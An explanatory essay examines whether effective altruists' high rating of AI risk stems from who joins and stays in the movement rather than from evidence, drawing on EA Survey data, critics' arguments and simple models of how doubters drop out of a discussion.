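# Selection effects and belief in AI risk among effective altruists

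## Who effective altruists are and how their concern about AI is measured

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time, and then do it. It took shape around 2010. Members compare problems by how many lives are at stake, how much attention others already give them, and how much an extra donation or career would change. In the early years this mostly led them to support cheap health measures in poor countries, with bednets against malaria as the standard example. That work continues. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, puts the number of lives saved through the charity evaluator GiveWell at about 340,000.

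The same way of comparing problems led many members to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, including human extinction. Roughly, they worry that developers will build systems that outperform people at most tasks before anyone knows how to make them pursue goals people would endorse, and that nobody could correct the systems afterwards.

This concern has made the movement a political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on it for promoting AI "doom". eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Effective altruists are also mostly male, white, young and highly educated, and a more careful criticism is that such a group might agree about AI mainly because of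 who joins and who stays, rather than because of the evidence. Testing this requires knowing who the members are, what question they answered about AI, and which of them answered it.

### The EA Survey

Most of what is known about who effective altruists are and how concerned they are about AI comes from the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. The survey goes back to 2014 and is now run by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works largely for effective altruist groups and funders. The latest results come from the 2024 wave, and the part on causes came out in December 2025. The newest figures on concern about AI are therefore about two years old and predate the political attacks of 2026.

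Effective altruism has no membership list from which to draw a random sample, so the EA Survey is opt-in. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with its community, "however loosely". The main part took about ten minutes, and one randomly chosen respondent won $1,000 to give to charity.

People reach the questionnaire through links on the movement's own websites and mailing lists. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* breaks down the 2020 respondents by the link they followed. About 23% came from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, 20% from the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and 15% from local groups. Emails to earlier respondents, the EA Newsletter and links that people passed on brought in roughly 10% each. Only 4% came from LessWrong and a related Reddit forum, sites where much of the early argument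 about AI risk took place, so an influx from there can't explain the survey's results. (The link someone clicked is a different thing from the route by which they first came to effective altruism, which may lie years back.)

People who came through different channels differed in their *engagement*, meaning how involved they said they were in effective altruism on the survey's five-point scale. Those from the EA Forum averaged 4.0 and those from 80,000 Hours 2.9. Views on causes varied less. Overall, 51% ranked a long-term cause (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear war and similar) at least as high as anything else. The figure was 57% among people from the Forum, 50% among those from 80,000 Hours and 46% among those from LessWrong and Reddit's sister forum. It was 25% among people from Giving What We Can, which asks members to pledge part of their income, but only 37 respondents came that way. Without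 that small channel, the figures range from 45% to 57%. The overall figure is then a weighted average of the remaining channels, so correcting for over-counting any of them could not move it outside that range.

That check is limited because it covers only people the survey reached who chose to answer. Nobody knows the makeup of the full membership, so the sample can't be corrected against a benchmark, as pollsters correct theirs against a census. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part. If so, the published ratings probably overstate concern about AI in the wider membership, because engaged respondents rate AI higher. In the 2020 data, 46% of respondents who refused any further contact put a long-term cause highest, against 53% of those most willing to hear from the survey team again. Those who refused are only a rough stand-in for people who never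 answer at all, but the seven-point gap suggests that the overstatement is modest.

Survey results also depend on who counts as an effective altruist. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Where its findings differ from the EA Survey's, it attributes the difference largely to the samples.

The sample also shrank by 42%, from 3,567 respondents in 2022 (Sleegers and Moss 2023, *EA Survey 2022*) to 2,078 in 2024. The number who rated causes fell from about 3,000 to about 1,850. But 2022 looks like the exception, since Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had 2,166 valid responses. Part of the fall may reflect a real contraction. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports moderate decreases in engagement with the Centre's programmes through 2023 and 2024, followed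 by growth of 20–25% in 2025. Weaker publicity for the survey would also reduce responses, and the counts alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

A sample like this can show the minimum number of people who hold a view. In 2024, for example, around 650 people who identify with effective altruism called AI risk a top priority. The sample also allows comparisons between kinds of respondent, provided that the decision to answer doesn't distort one kind much more than another. It can't give the percentage of all effective altruists who hold a view, and confidence intervals don't solve this problem because they allow only for chance variation. The 95% interval for the share of men in 2024, 66.7% to 70.9%, doesn't account for how people who never opened the survey link might differ from those who answered.

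### Who answers

In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men and 26.3% women, with most of the remainder non-binary. Three quarters were white and about a tenth Asian. 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 12% in the centre and under 5% on the right, while 7% identified as libertarian. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The critics' description of the membership is therefore broadly right. It has long been right about gender, as the share of men was 76% in 2014 and has stayed between 66% and 72% since 2017.

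Effective altruism still recruits at universities, but "student movement" no longer describes the people who answer its survey. The median respondent was 25 in 2014 and 31 in 2024, partly because existing members have aged and partly because newcomers are older. People who joined in the early years were about 25 on average when they first got involved, while recent joiners were about 28. In 2024, fewer than a quarter of respondents were students, and 57% had full-time jobs.

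Elsey and Moss (2025) found in *EA Survey 2024* that most respondents live outside the movement's major hubs, with 6.7% in London and 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area. About a third live in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and another third elsewhere in Europe. The share of respondents who are white fell from 83% in 2018 to 75%.

### What they say about AI

The survey's main measure of concern is a priority rating. Respondents go through a list of causes and indicate how much effective altruists should prioritise each one. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, give the wording of the five options, which in slightly shortened form are:

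1. no resources at all
2. some resources, though the cause is not a priority
3. significant resources, but less than the top priorities
4. a near-top priority
5. the top priority

Respondents rate each cause separately, so they can give a 5 to several. In 2022, 26% gave their highest rating to both a long-term cause and a near-term one such as global poverty.

In 2024 about 70% of respondents gave AI risk a 4 or a 5, and 35% gave it a 5, the top rating. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% also gave global health and poverty a 4 or a 5, and 30% gave it a 5. Both causes averaged just under 4. Biosecurity came next, with 62% giving it a 4 or a 5.

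About 600 people answered a supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24 that asked them to divide a budget among causes, which forces a choice that the rating scale does not. AI risk came second, with an average of 23.2% of resources, behind global health and development with 29.7%. On average, then, respondents gave more than three quarters of resources to causes other than AI risk.

The trend in concern about AI is clearer than the level of concern. In 2015, global health and poverty was the top-rated cause by a wide margin. AI's rating has risen steadily since then and had caught up by 2024. Ratings for most other causes peaked around 2020 and then fell. Only AI risk and animal welfare gained between 2022 and 2024.

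Some of this rise could come from a change in who answered. Elsey and Moss classed 44% of respondents as highly engaged in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, and highly engaged people rate AI higher. But the rating also rose among the less engaged over those years, so the changing mix can't explain all of it and may not explain much. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of resources to go to longtermist causes, and the rest wanted 29.7%. With a gap of that size, an eleven-point rise in the highly engaged share would raise the overall average by roughly one point.

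### Why a rating is not a probability

A person's rating of AI risk reflects at least how likely they think a catastrophe is, how bad they think it would be, and whether they think more money or effort would help. A 5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean they think AI will probably kill us.

A respondent who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% might answer 5 because they care a great deal about the generations that would then never exist and think safety research is short of good people. Another might put the chance at 20% but give a lower rating, 2, because they believe outsiders can't influence the companies involved. The phrase "by EAs" in the question can also lower a rating, because someone may think a problem is terrible and still want effective altruists to leave it to the governments already spending heavily on it.

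In 2022, Elsey and Moss also asked respondents how much they agreed with several general statements about values. One expressed longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or among the most, when doing good. Others concerned comfort with low-probability, high-impact projects and rough neutrality about risk. People who agreed with these statements tended to rate AI risk higher, but agreement was much more weakly linked to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. Agreement with the longtermist statement correlated at 0.46 with a general preference for long-term over near-term causes. That is a strong correlation for a single survey item, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that preference.

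Longtermism can't fully explain the AI ratings either. Only 46% of respondents agreed with the longtermist statement in 2022, and average agreement had fallen slightly by 2024, when about 70% rated AI at or near the top. If the share agreeing was still about the same, at least roughly a quarter of all respondents rated AI that highly without endorsing longtermism. Some of them presumably expect a catastrophe soon enough to threaten people who are already alive.

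In the current dispute, Olvera argues that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. We can't tell from the survey whether this is true. Although 70% of respondents gave AI a 4 or a 5, a respondent could give either rating without believing that AI will kill everyone.

### Selection and persuasion

A rising average, or a high one, can come about in several ways. Imagine a group of 90 people, of whom 30 are programmers and 60 do other work. Among the programmers 24 (80%) call AI a top priority, and among the others 12 (20%) do. That makes 36 concerned members, or 40% of the group. Some years later the group again has 90 members, and 54 of them, or 60%, are concerned. Any of these histories would do it:

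- *Selection on traits*: people enter or stay because of features such as gender, profession or values, which may go with the belief. Thirty of the non-programmers leave and thirty programmers replace them, each set typical of its profession. Six concerned members go and 24 arrive.
- *Selection on belief*: people enter or stay because they already hold the belief. Eighteen doubters leave, and for each one somebody of the same profession joins who is already worried about AI.
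- *Persuasion*: someone who is already a member changes their mind. Nobody joins or leaves, and 18 of the original doubters become concerned.

Both kinds of selection produce what this literature calls a selection effect, a pattern in a group's beliefs that comes from who joins or leaves. The labels apply whether or not people have good reasons for their beliefs. For example, selection on belief includes someone who joins after reading the case for AI risk and finding it convincing, while persuasion includes a member who comes to agree because all their friends do.

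The group average is the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires other data. One method, reweighting, recalculates the average as if the mix of members were different, while keeping each subgroup's answers the same. Under selection on traits, reweighting the imaginary group to its earlier mix of 30 programmers and 60 others returns the figure to 40%. In the other two cases the professional mix never changed, so reweighting by profession leaves the figure at 60%. Telling those two apart requires following individuals from one survey to the next.

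Recent joiners include more women than earlier ones do. Sleegers and Moss point out that this could mean the movement now recruits more women, or that women leave faster, which would leave fewer of them in the older intakes. They compared the same intakes across successive surveys and found no consistent sign that women leave faster.

Rethink Priorities also tracked individual respondents' political views. The share calling themselves "left", as opposed to "centre left", fell between 2022 and 2024. The data suggest that this was more because people changed their answers than because left-wingers quit after the movement's scandals, as one reader suspected they had. Of 228 "left" respondents whom the team could follow into 2024, 61 had moved to "centre left". Left-wingers disappeared from the sample only slightly more often than people on the centre left, at 77% against 73%. Such high rates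 of disappearance make this kind of evidence weak, since a missing person may have left the movement, skipped the survey or used another email address.

The published trend for AI compares whole survey waves, or more and less engaged respondents within them. Because it doesn't follow individuals, it can't separate members who changed their minds from newcomers who were already convinced.

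## The view that concern about AI reflects who joins

Critics have traced the movement's interest in AI to its membership since at least 2015. That summer the journalist Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's offices in Mountain View. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015), he described effective altruism as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers" and wrote that its ideas increasingly reflected the "class position and interests" of its members. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI. He complained that computer science majors had persuaded one another that their own kind of research was the best way to save the world.

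Matthews also explicitly blamed the movement's lack of diversity for intellectual blinders, which he said had led to its preoccupation with AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised him as claiming that the dominance of white male tech workers was skewing the movement's focus.

Matthews's evidence was what he saw and heard over one weekend at a conference at Google. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he concedes that he was wrong to dismiss AI, and recalls that the main panel discussed AI takeover and that most of his conversations were about AI risk. But people who travel to such a conference are not typical members. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015) that members focused on AI were a minority. They noted that just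 before the AI panel, the audience had heard from a Google executive who directed $100 million a year to education, development and renewable energy. That year's EA Survey supports them, as respondents rated global poverty well above every other cause. Matthews was describing a minority of members, though their priorities have since spread.

The article also criticized the habit of multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical stakes. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) and Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* addressed that objection, which doesn't depend on who joins the movement.

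### How unrepresentative the members are

Later critics make similar claims about composition, but not all about the same people. In WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, called the whole movement an "overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. The EA Survey only partly supports this description. Men are 69% of respondents and white people are 75%, so about 52% would be white men if the two traits were unrelated. Most respondents live outside the movement's major hubs.

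Gebru's evidence concerns money and recruitment, and she gives no membership figures. She lists billionaires who have paid for work on preventing an AI apocalypse, among them Elon Musk, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and argues that research priorities follow the funding. She adds that effective altruists give grants for recruiting on major campuses and teach AI safety at universities such as Stanford. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) also covers the funding, and describes the "tech and billionaire classes" backing longtermist funds as mostly male and white. Most of this supports a claim about influence, since donors can change what a movement works on without changing who joins it. The campus recruiting is more relevant to who joins, because if students take a course on AI safety, accept the argument and then join, the movement is selecting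 for that belief.

*Doing EA Better* (2023), an essay of more than 20,000 words, gives the fullest description of the typical member. It was written by about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). They call the average member "Sam". Sam is a white man under 40 who grew up in a well-off North American or Western European family. He is an atheist, a utilitarian and a political centrist, and he studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. Sam's gender, ethnicity and age match the survey reasonably well, but his politics do not, since most respondents are left of centre. The writers based the description on their own experience, and they warn that they can't back some of their claims with citations.

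Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research institutes on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they criticised their own field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that its dominant framework combines three beliefs that few people share:

- transhumanism, which sees value in enhanced, "posthuman" forms of life
- total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the most well-being in total, whoever enjoys it
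- strong longtermism, on which we may have to choose whatever is best for the very distant future

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey sampled researchers on existential risk, so the figures show that the ideas are uncommon but are weak evidence of who works in the field. Their better evidence is that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area and depends on a few very rich donors.

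### From membership to belief

People with an unusual background could still hold ordinary views about AI, so the critics also need to explain how membership shapes belief. Cremer and Kemp offer the most developed explanation. In the book version of their paper (2024), they point out that the story of how AI would cause extinction is far from complete, that experts disagree strongly about it, and that it concerns a kind of system nobody has built. They argue that a judgement based on so little data will partly be "an expression of researchers' personal preferences, biases, and imagination". They contrast AI with climate change, which the field ranks lower even though there is far more data on it.

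Personal traits could plausibly affect concern about AI because people fall back on prior assumptions when evidence is thin, and those assumptions vary with background and temperament. If so, traits should matter less as evidence about AI accumulates, and any strong effect they had in 2015 may be weaker now.

*Doing EA Better* argues that hiring, funding and recruitment also select for certain people. It says that employers and funders often prefer inexperienced people who share the movement's outlook to experts who don't, and that university groups recruit where people like the typical effective altruist are found. It says the resulting priorities "fit rather well with the disciplinary and cultural backgrounds of us EAs", but allows that this could be a coincidence and that the priorities could be correct.

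Much of the critics' case against homogeneity comes from research on collective intelligence, which they read as showing that diverse groups solve problems better. That research gives no reason to expect a homogeneous group's errors to run in one direction. A group of Sams might have a blind spot that makes it underrate a danger. To explain why effective altruists would worry too much about AI, the critics need to identify traits that increase concern, most obviously an interest in computers or a taste for speculative argument.

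Matthews's line about the computer science majors strictly describes persuasion rather than selection, since people who convince each other have changed their minds. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects old forum posts that also suggest persuasion. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Techdirt concludes that the movement draws people in with one cause and steers them to another.

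By MacAskill's account, members were already coming round to concern about existential risk near the start of the movement's expansion to include rich tech leaders in the 2010s. This also complicates the story told by critics such as the student magazine 34th Street (2026), which describes the movement as taking on its "peculiar new philosophy" as it expanded.

However, the composition view is compatible with many members being persuaded after they join, because who joins determines who hears the case for AI risk. Suppose that half of the programmers who hear it accept it, but only a tenth of the nurses do. A movement full of programmers will end up worried about AI even if none of them joined for that reason. Evidence that members changed their minds after joining therefore wouldn't be enough to refute the view. One would also have to show that members from different backgrounds change their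 minds at similar rates.

### The argument in four premises

None of these critics sets the argument out in steps. Assembled from what they wrote, it has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. The membership is unrepresentative.
2. Traits that are common among members raise concern about AI independently of the evidence.
3. A differently composed group would therefore be less concerned.
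4. So the group's concern is weak evidence of danger.

The first three premises are empirical. The EA Survey's figures on gender, ethnicity and education show that premise 1 is true if members are compared with the general public. Members would look less unusual compared with graduates of the same universities or people in the same professions. The right comparison depends on the question. Cremer and Kemp want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking, which is partly a question of values. For a forecast about technology, people with similar knowledge may be the better comparison.

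A first test of premise 2 is whether men, programmers or longtermists in the EA Survey rate AI higher than other respondents. But a programmer might rate AI higher because of something programmers know, in which case the trait isn't affecting the rating independently of the evidence. To separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the evidence, researchers would have to compare people who have seen the same evidence.

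Comparisons among members also miss any trait that nearly all of them share. If almost everyone who joins enjoys abstract argument, that taste will barely correlate with concern inside the group, even if it is the main reason the group is concerned. Statisticians call this range restriction, and avoiding it requires data on people outside the movement.

Reweighting gives a first estimate for premise 3. Leaving aside respondents who are neither men nor women, men made up about 72% of the 2024 sample. Reweighting to an even split would lower their share by 22 percentage points, so the overall share giving AI a 4 or a 5 would change by 22% of the gap between men and women. If, hypothetically, 75% of men and 60% of women gave AI one of those ratings, the overall share would fall from about 71% to 67.5%. To bring the actual 70% down to 50% through gender alone, about 95% of men and only 5% of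 women would have to rate AI that highly. Reweighting by several traits together could change the figure more, provided that each has a gap of its own.

Reweighting also assumes that women who haven't joined would answer like the women who have, but they may well answer differently, because the women in the sample went through the same selection as the men. A stronger test would be to survey people outside the movement, preferably after they had studied the case for AI risk.

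Some people who worry about the movement's lack of diversity would probably reject premise 3. An anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours' *How should the effective altruism community think about diversity?* (2020) found a shortage of women suspicious because "there are a lot of women who would agree with these ideas". The remark was about effective altruism in general, but if it also holds for AI, recruiting those women would make the movement more representative without much changing its level of concern.

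Premise 4 is a claim about what counts as evidence, and no survey can show whether it follows from the other three. Cremer and Kemp don't assert Premise 4. They write that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They object to relying on a single unrepresentative outlook when so much is uncertain.

Premise 4 is also about danger, whereas priority ratings depend partly on values. If the movement attracts longtermists, selection could raise its ratings of AI even if these members assign catastrophe the same probability as everyone else. Cremer and Kemp's evidence about unusual moral views mostly supports this selection for values. But they also accept that most people would probably agree that extinction is worth avoiding, so unusual values explain less of the concern when the fear is that AI will kill everyone.

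### Selection without bad reasoning

The critics often mix this argument with a different one, that technologists believe what flatters or pays them. Matthews wrote of members' "interests" as well as their class position. *Doing EA Better*, in a separate section on motivated reasoning, treats it as suspicious that the movement's estimates favour paying "analytic philosophers and computer scientists like us" to work on problems from their favourite science fiction.

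*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a reply from a few months after Matthews's article, answers the second charge. According to its author, the first people to worry were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers than computer scientists, who were relatively resistant. Most of the early worriers felt anxious and powerless rather than heroic, and nearly all had thought they could do a lot of good in some other cause. The author adds that the money in computer science was in ordinary companies, so it would have been more profitable to believe that programmers should get rich and donate.

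These points carry less weight for people who joined later, because concern about AI could by then lead to a paid job. By Cremer and Kemp's count, the foundation Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

But selection can raise a group's average estimate of AI risk without any such motive. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, everyone studies the case for AI risk carefully and honestly. The 200 who like abstract argument put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average, and the other 800 put it at 1%, so the overall average is 2.8%. A movement that appeals to people who like abstract argument then recruits 90 members from the first group and 10 from the second. Its average is 9.1%, more than three times as high, although nobody joined because of AI, stood to gain or reasoned badly.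 The example doesn't show which average is closer to the truth.

The two charges predict different things about individuals. If money shapes belief, people should become more worried after they take a job or a grant in AI safety, and more worried than equally well-informed colleagues paid for something else. If selection is responsible, they were already worried, or already the kind of people the argument would persuade, before anyone offered to pay them.

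## The view that people who doubt the argument leave the discussion

A second explanation for the agreement about AI is selection on belief, which doesn't depend on members' gender, profession or values. People who find the case for AI risk weak mostly stop reading about it and turn to something else. People who find it convincing keep reading, get to know one another and write much of what the next reader will see. This could make a group agree even if its members matched the general public on every trait in the EA Survey, so reweighting would not detect it.

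### How a discussion loses its doubters

The economist Philip Trammell described the process in an essay titled *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, and Noosphere89 (2025) quotes its central passage under the same title. Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and each person judges the strength of those arguments with a random error that averages out to zero. Those who find the arguments too weak give up, while those who find them promising take their remaining objections to a believer, who answers with a second round, and so on.

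Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument with five steps. For AI risk, the steps might be that developers will build systems that outperform people at most tasks, that they will do so fairly soon, that the systems will pursue goals people wouldn't endorse, that nobody will be able to correct them, and that the result will be a catastrophe rather than a setback. At each step, 70% of the remaining listeners accept the claim and the other 30% leave.

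| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

At the end, 168 people accept the conclusion and 832 don't. If ten of the doubters also read to the end, 178 people know the whole case and 94% of them believe it, compared with 17% of the original thousand. The 17% would have been no higher if everyone had read all five steps, provided that people's reactions to one step are unrelated to their reactions to the next.

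The believers also have an answer to almost every doubter. Someone who left at step 3, for example, doubted a step that most people who heard it accepted, including all 168 who believe the conclusion. The same is true of someone who left at step 1 or step 5. Believers can therefore say, correctly, that each doubter's objection fails to convince most people who know the reply to it. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position". It would feel secure whether or not the conclusion is true, because five true but difficult steps would shrink an audience in the same way.

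The result depends heavily on the assumption that people's reactions to the steps are unrelated. If the same 700 people were disposed to accept all five steps, 700 would reach the end, and everyone who left would do so at step 1. Real audiences presumably fall between these two extremes. The more reactions depend on a lasting disposition, such as a taste for abstract argument, the closer this explanation comes to the critics' explanation about traits.

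Early steps in an argument can also drive away the people best able to criticise later ones. In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, the user 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story puts off everyone except those likely to pay. By the same logic, a movement whose first step puts people off will face fewer objections to later steps, even if nobody intends this. For instance, a biologist who finds talk of superintelligence absurd may leave before reaching a claim about engineered viruses that she could have corrected.

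There is some anecdotal evidence of people dropping out in this way. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted the existential risk from advanced AI or thought the movement overrated it. The interviewer had also come across many sceptics in casual conversations with members. Some had well-reasoned arguments, but others relied on points that the interviewer thought had already been refuted. They had never come across the refutation and had "stopped thinking about it". Casual conversations can't show how common this is, but they do show that people can leave the discussion of AI and still belong to the effective altruism movement.

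Some people who are unconvinced stay in the discussion. In her talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace recalls that on her first day in America, in 2008, an acquaintance urged her to stop what she was doing and work on AI risk. She wasn't convinced, but she said she would think about it, and she was still thinking about it when she gave the talk years later.

A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* objects that if believers are just people whose random errors happened to run in one direction, one more good counterargument should change many of their minds. In the example above, a sixth step as demanding as the others would remove about 50 of the 168. People with unusual beliefs are usually much harder to persuade than that, so the commenter suspects that systematic biases led them there, possibly including a wish to agree with friends. A model of random drop-out omits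 such biases.

The other objection is that effective altruists routinely compare many causes. Someone who studies the cases for AI safety, animal welfare and malaria prevention can't conclude that each is the world's most important problem, so at least some people who know each case well must reject that conclusion. This weakens Trammell's model as a description of effective altruism as a whole, but the objection has less force for people who study only AI.

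### Which arguments get written

Trammell's process makes counting believers misleading. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in a 2023 essay that selection also distorts the arguments themselves. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, he wrote, and no community had put the same effort into looking for opposing arguments. To a fair-minded reader who weighs everything in print, one side may therefore look stronger mainly because more people have worked on it.

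Sempere objected to very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, though his own was about 10%. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts, and thought it telling that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried.

The essay quotes a discussion among members of Samotsvety, the author's forecasting team, in which one member compares advocates of AI risk to Christian apologists. The member argues that apologists, libertarians and Marxists often sincerely feel they are winning the argument, because they have an answer to every common objection and their opponents haven't heard those answers. The member adds that there are far more full-time apologists than full-time "anti-apologists", so the arguments seem to favor the apologists even to an honest person who ends up among them.

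The forecaster thinks the people who would have to correct the imbalance are unlikely to spend years as dissidents in the field, because their first reaction to the case for AI risk is that the chance can't be more than one in a million. Examples include neuroscientists who think bigger neural networks won't achieve the relevant abilities, engineers who see progress in machine learning as slow, and policy specialists who expect things to turn out safe by default. Asked on the spot, such people would probably give weak reasons that advocates could easily rebut. If they had to work on their reasons for years, their case might be "much more competitive".

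This affects how much one can learn from bad criticism. Raemon, replying to Noosphere89, had for a while held back from fully accepting the argument, in case clever people were arguing for something false. Over four years, reading the critics helped change Raemon's mind, because they often seemed not to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this was evidence for the argument, but thought it was limited. The forecasters' account explains why. Critics who have spent an afternoon on the subject will write poor replies whether or not the argument is sound, so their poor replies are only weak evidence that it is. A poor reply from a critic who had worked on the problem for years would be more informative.

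Social pressure can bias the record further, even if no one lies. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a world in which each new fact is equally likely to favour the Greens, the Blues or neither. Greens are free to report any fact, but their neighbours begin to punish anyone who mentions more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones. Given ten facts of each kind, a careful Green will report all ten Green facts but only three Blue ones. If each fact multiplies the odds in its side's favour by 1.2, a listener who takes the reports at face value will favour the Greens by about 3.6 to 1, although the full set of facts is evenly balanced.

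People disagree about how much effective altruists punish doubt about AI risk. Matthew Barnett, who spends much of his time arguing against claims of AI risk, writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that some reactions he has met in the movement resemble those of a cult, and that he saw much less of this ten years earlier. This is one person's experience, and Barnett has continued to publish his doubts on the movement's forum.

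Whether newcomers see counterarguments does seem to affect their views. AI Impacts, a research group, ran what it called a casual survey of the American public about arguments for AI risk. In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the chance of doom, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, though many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. In a larger round without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The first round was tiny, and spending a few minutes on a questionnaire is very different from reading about the subject for years. Still, the direction of the average change depended on whether participants saw counterarguments.

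### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Surveys of philosophers can help check the forecasters' analogy, because they have asked both specialists in philosophy of religion and other philosophers whether they believe in God. In the PhilPapers Survey of 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned philosophers at 99 leading departments. About 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, and about 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Among the few dozen specialists in philosophy of religion, about 72% favoured theism.

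Taken alone, the figure for specialists suggests that careful study of the arguments for God leads most people to believe. It could also arise without anyone changing their mind, if theists were about fifteen times as likely as other philosophers to choose the specialism. That difference is large but not absurd, since the subject matters so much to believers personally.

Helen De Cruz (2018), in *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views*, asked philosophers of religion what had influenced their work, and many of the religious ones traced their interest in the field to their faith. Because she relied on volunteers' memories, her study can't show precisely how many specialists were already believers when they entered the field and how many were converted by the arguments. But it does show that the majority view among specialists is a poor guide to how the arguments would affect an undecided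 philosopher.

The analogy holds only in part. Most religious philosophers presumably acquired their faith from their families, long before they read any proof of God's existence, so their faith doesn't show that anyone finds the proofs convincing. Hardly anyone grows up believing in AI risk. People usually come to believe in it by hearing the arguments, which shows that at least some listeners find them convincing. If selection produced the agreement about AI, it would have to work mainly through people's reactions to the first arguments they hear, as in Trammell's process.

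Philosophy of religion also shows the risk of relying too much on the presence of critics. Universities pay atheists to work in the field, and about a fifth of the specialists in the 2009 survey leaned towards atheism. Despite this lasting and well-informed opposition, the field's membership is still very different from that of philosophy as a whole.

### What a head count shows

A small calculation shows how much the departure of doubters can weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose 30% of people who hear a strong argument accept it, while only 5% accept a weak one, and someone who can't judge the argument directly wants to infer its strength from how others react.

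The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the argument is strong. If we pick one person at random from everyone who heard the argument, and that person accepts it, the ratio is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. An observer who began with a 20% probability that the argument was strong, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. If the person rejects it, the ratio is 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74, and the probability falls to about 16%.

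Now suppose that everyone who rejects the argument leaves, and the observer meets only people who accept it. The observer would find the same agreement whether the argument was strong or weak, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer should stay at 20%, no matter how many members they meet.

The size of the group would still help an observer judge the argument if the observer knew how many people had heard it. If a strong argument convinces 300 of every 1,000 listeners and a weak one convinces 50, a group of 300 believers could remain from 1,000 people who heard a strong argument or 6,000 who heard a weak one. The EA Survey has the same gap, because nobody knows how many people heard the case for AI risk and left. Researchers can partly fill this gap by paying forecasters to study the case whether or not they find it convincing.

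In practice some doubters stay. The next table uses the same acceptance rates and assumes that everyone who accepts the argument stays and that some share of those who reject it stay too. The last column gives the likelihood ratio from meeting one randomly chosen member who agrees.

| Doubters who stay | Agreement if the argument is strong | Agreement if it is weak | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
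| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2% | 96% | 72% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 81% | 34% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 46% | 10% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 30% | 5% | 6 |

If even a few doubters stay, the level of agreement in the group gives some information about the argument's strength. If one in ten doubters stays, a strong argument produces a group in which about four fifths agree, while a weak one produces a group in which about a third do. An observer who knew what share of doubters stayed could easily tell the two cases apart by polling the members.

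Without that knowledge, the level of agreement doesn't show how strong the argument is. Agreement of 70% could result from a strong argument if 18% of doubters stay, or from a weak one if only about 2% do. A similar share of EA Survey respondents rated AI a 4 or a 5, and that figure is ambiguous in the same way, although giving a high rating isn't quite the same as accepting an argument.
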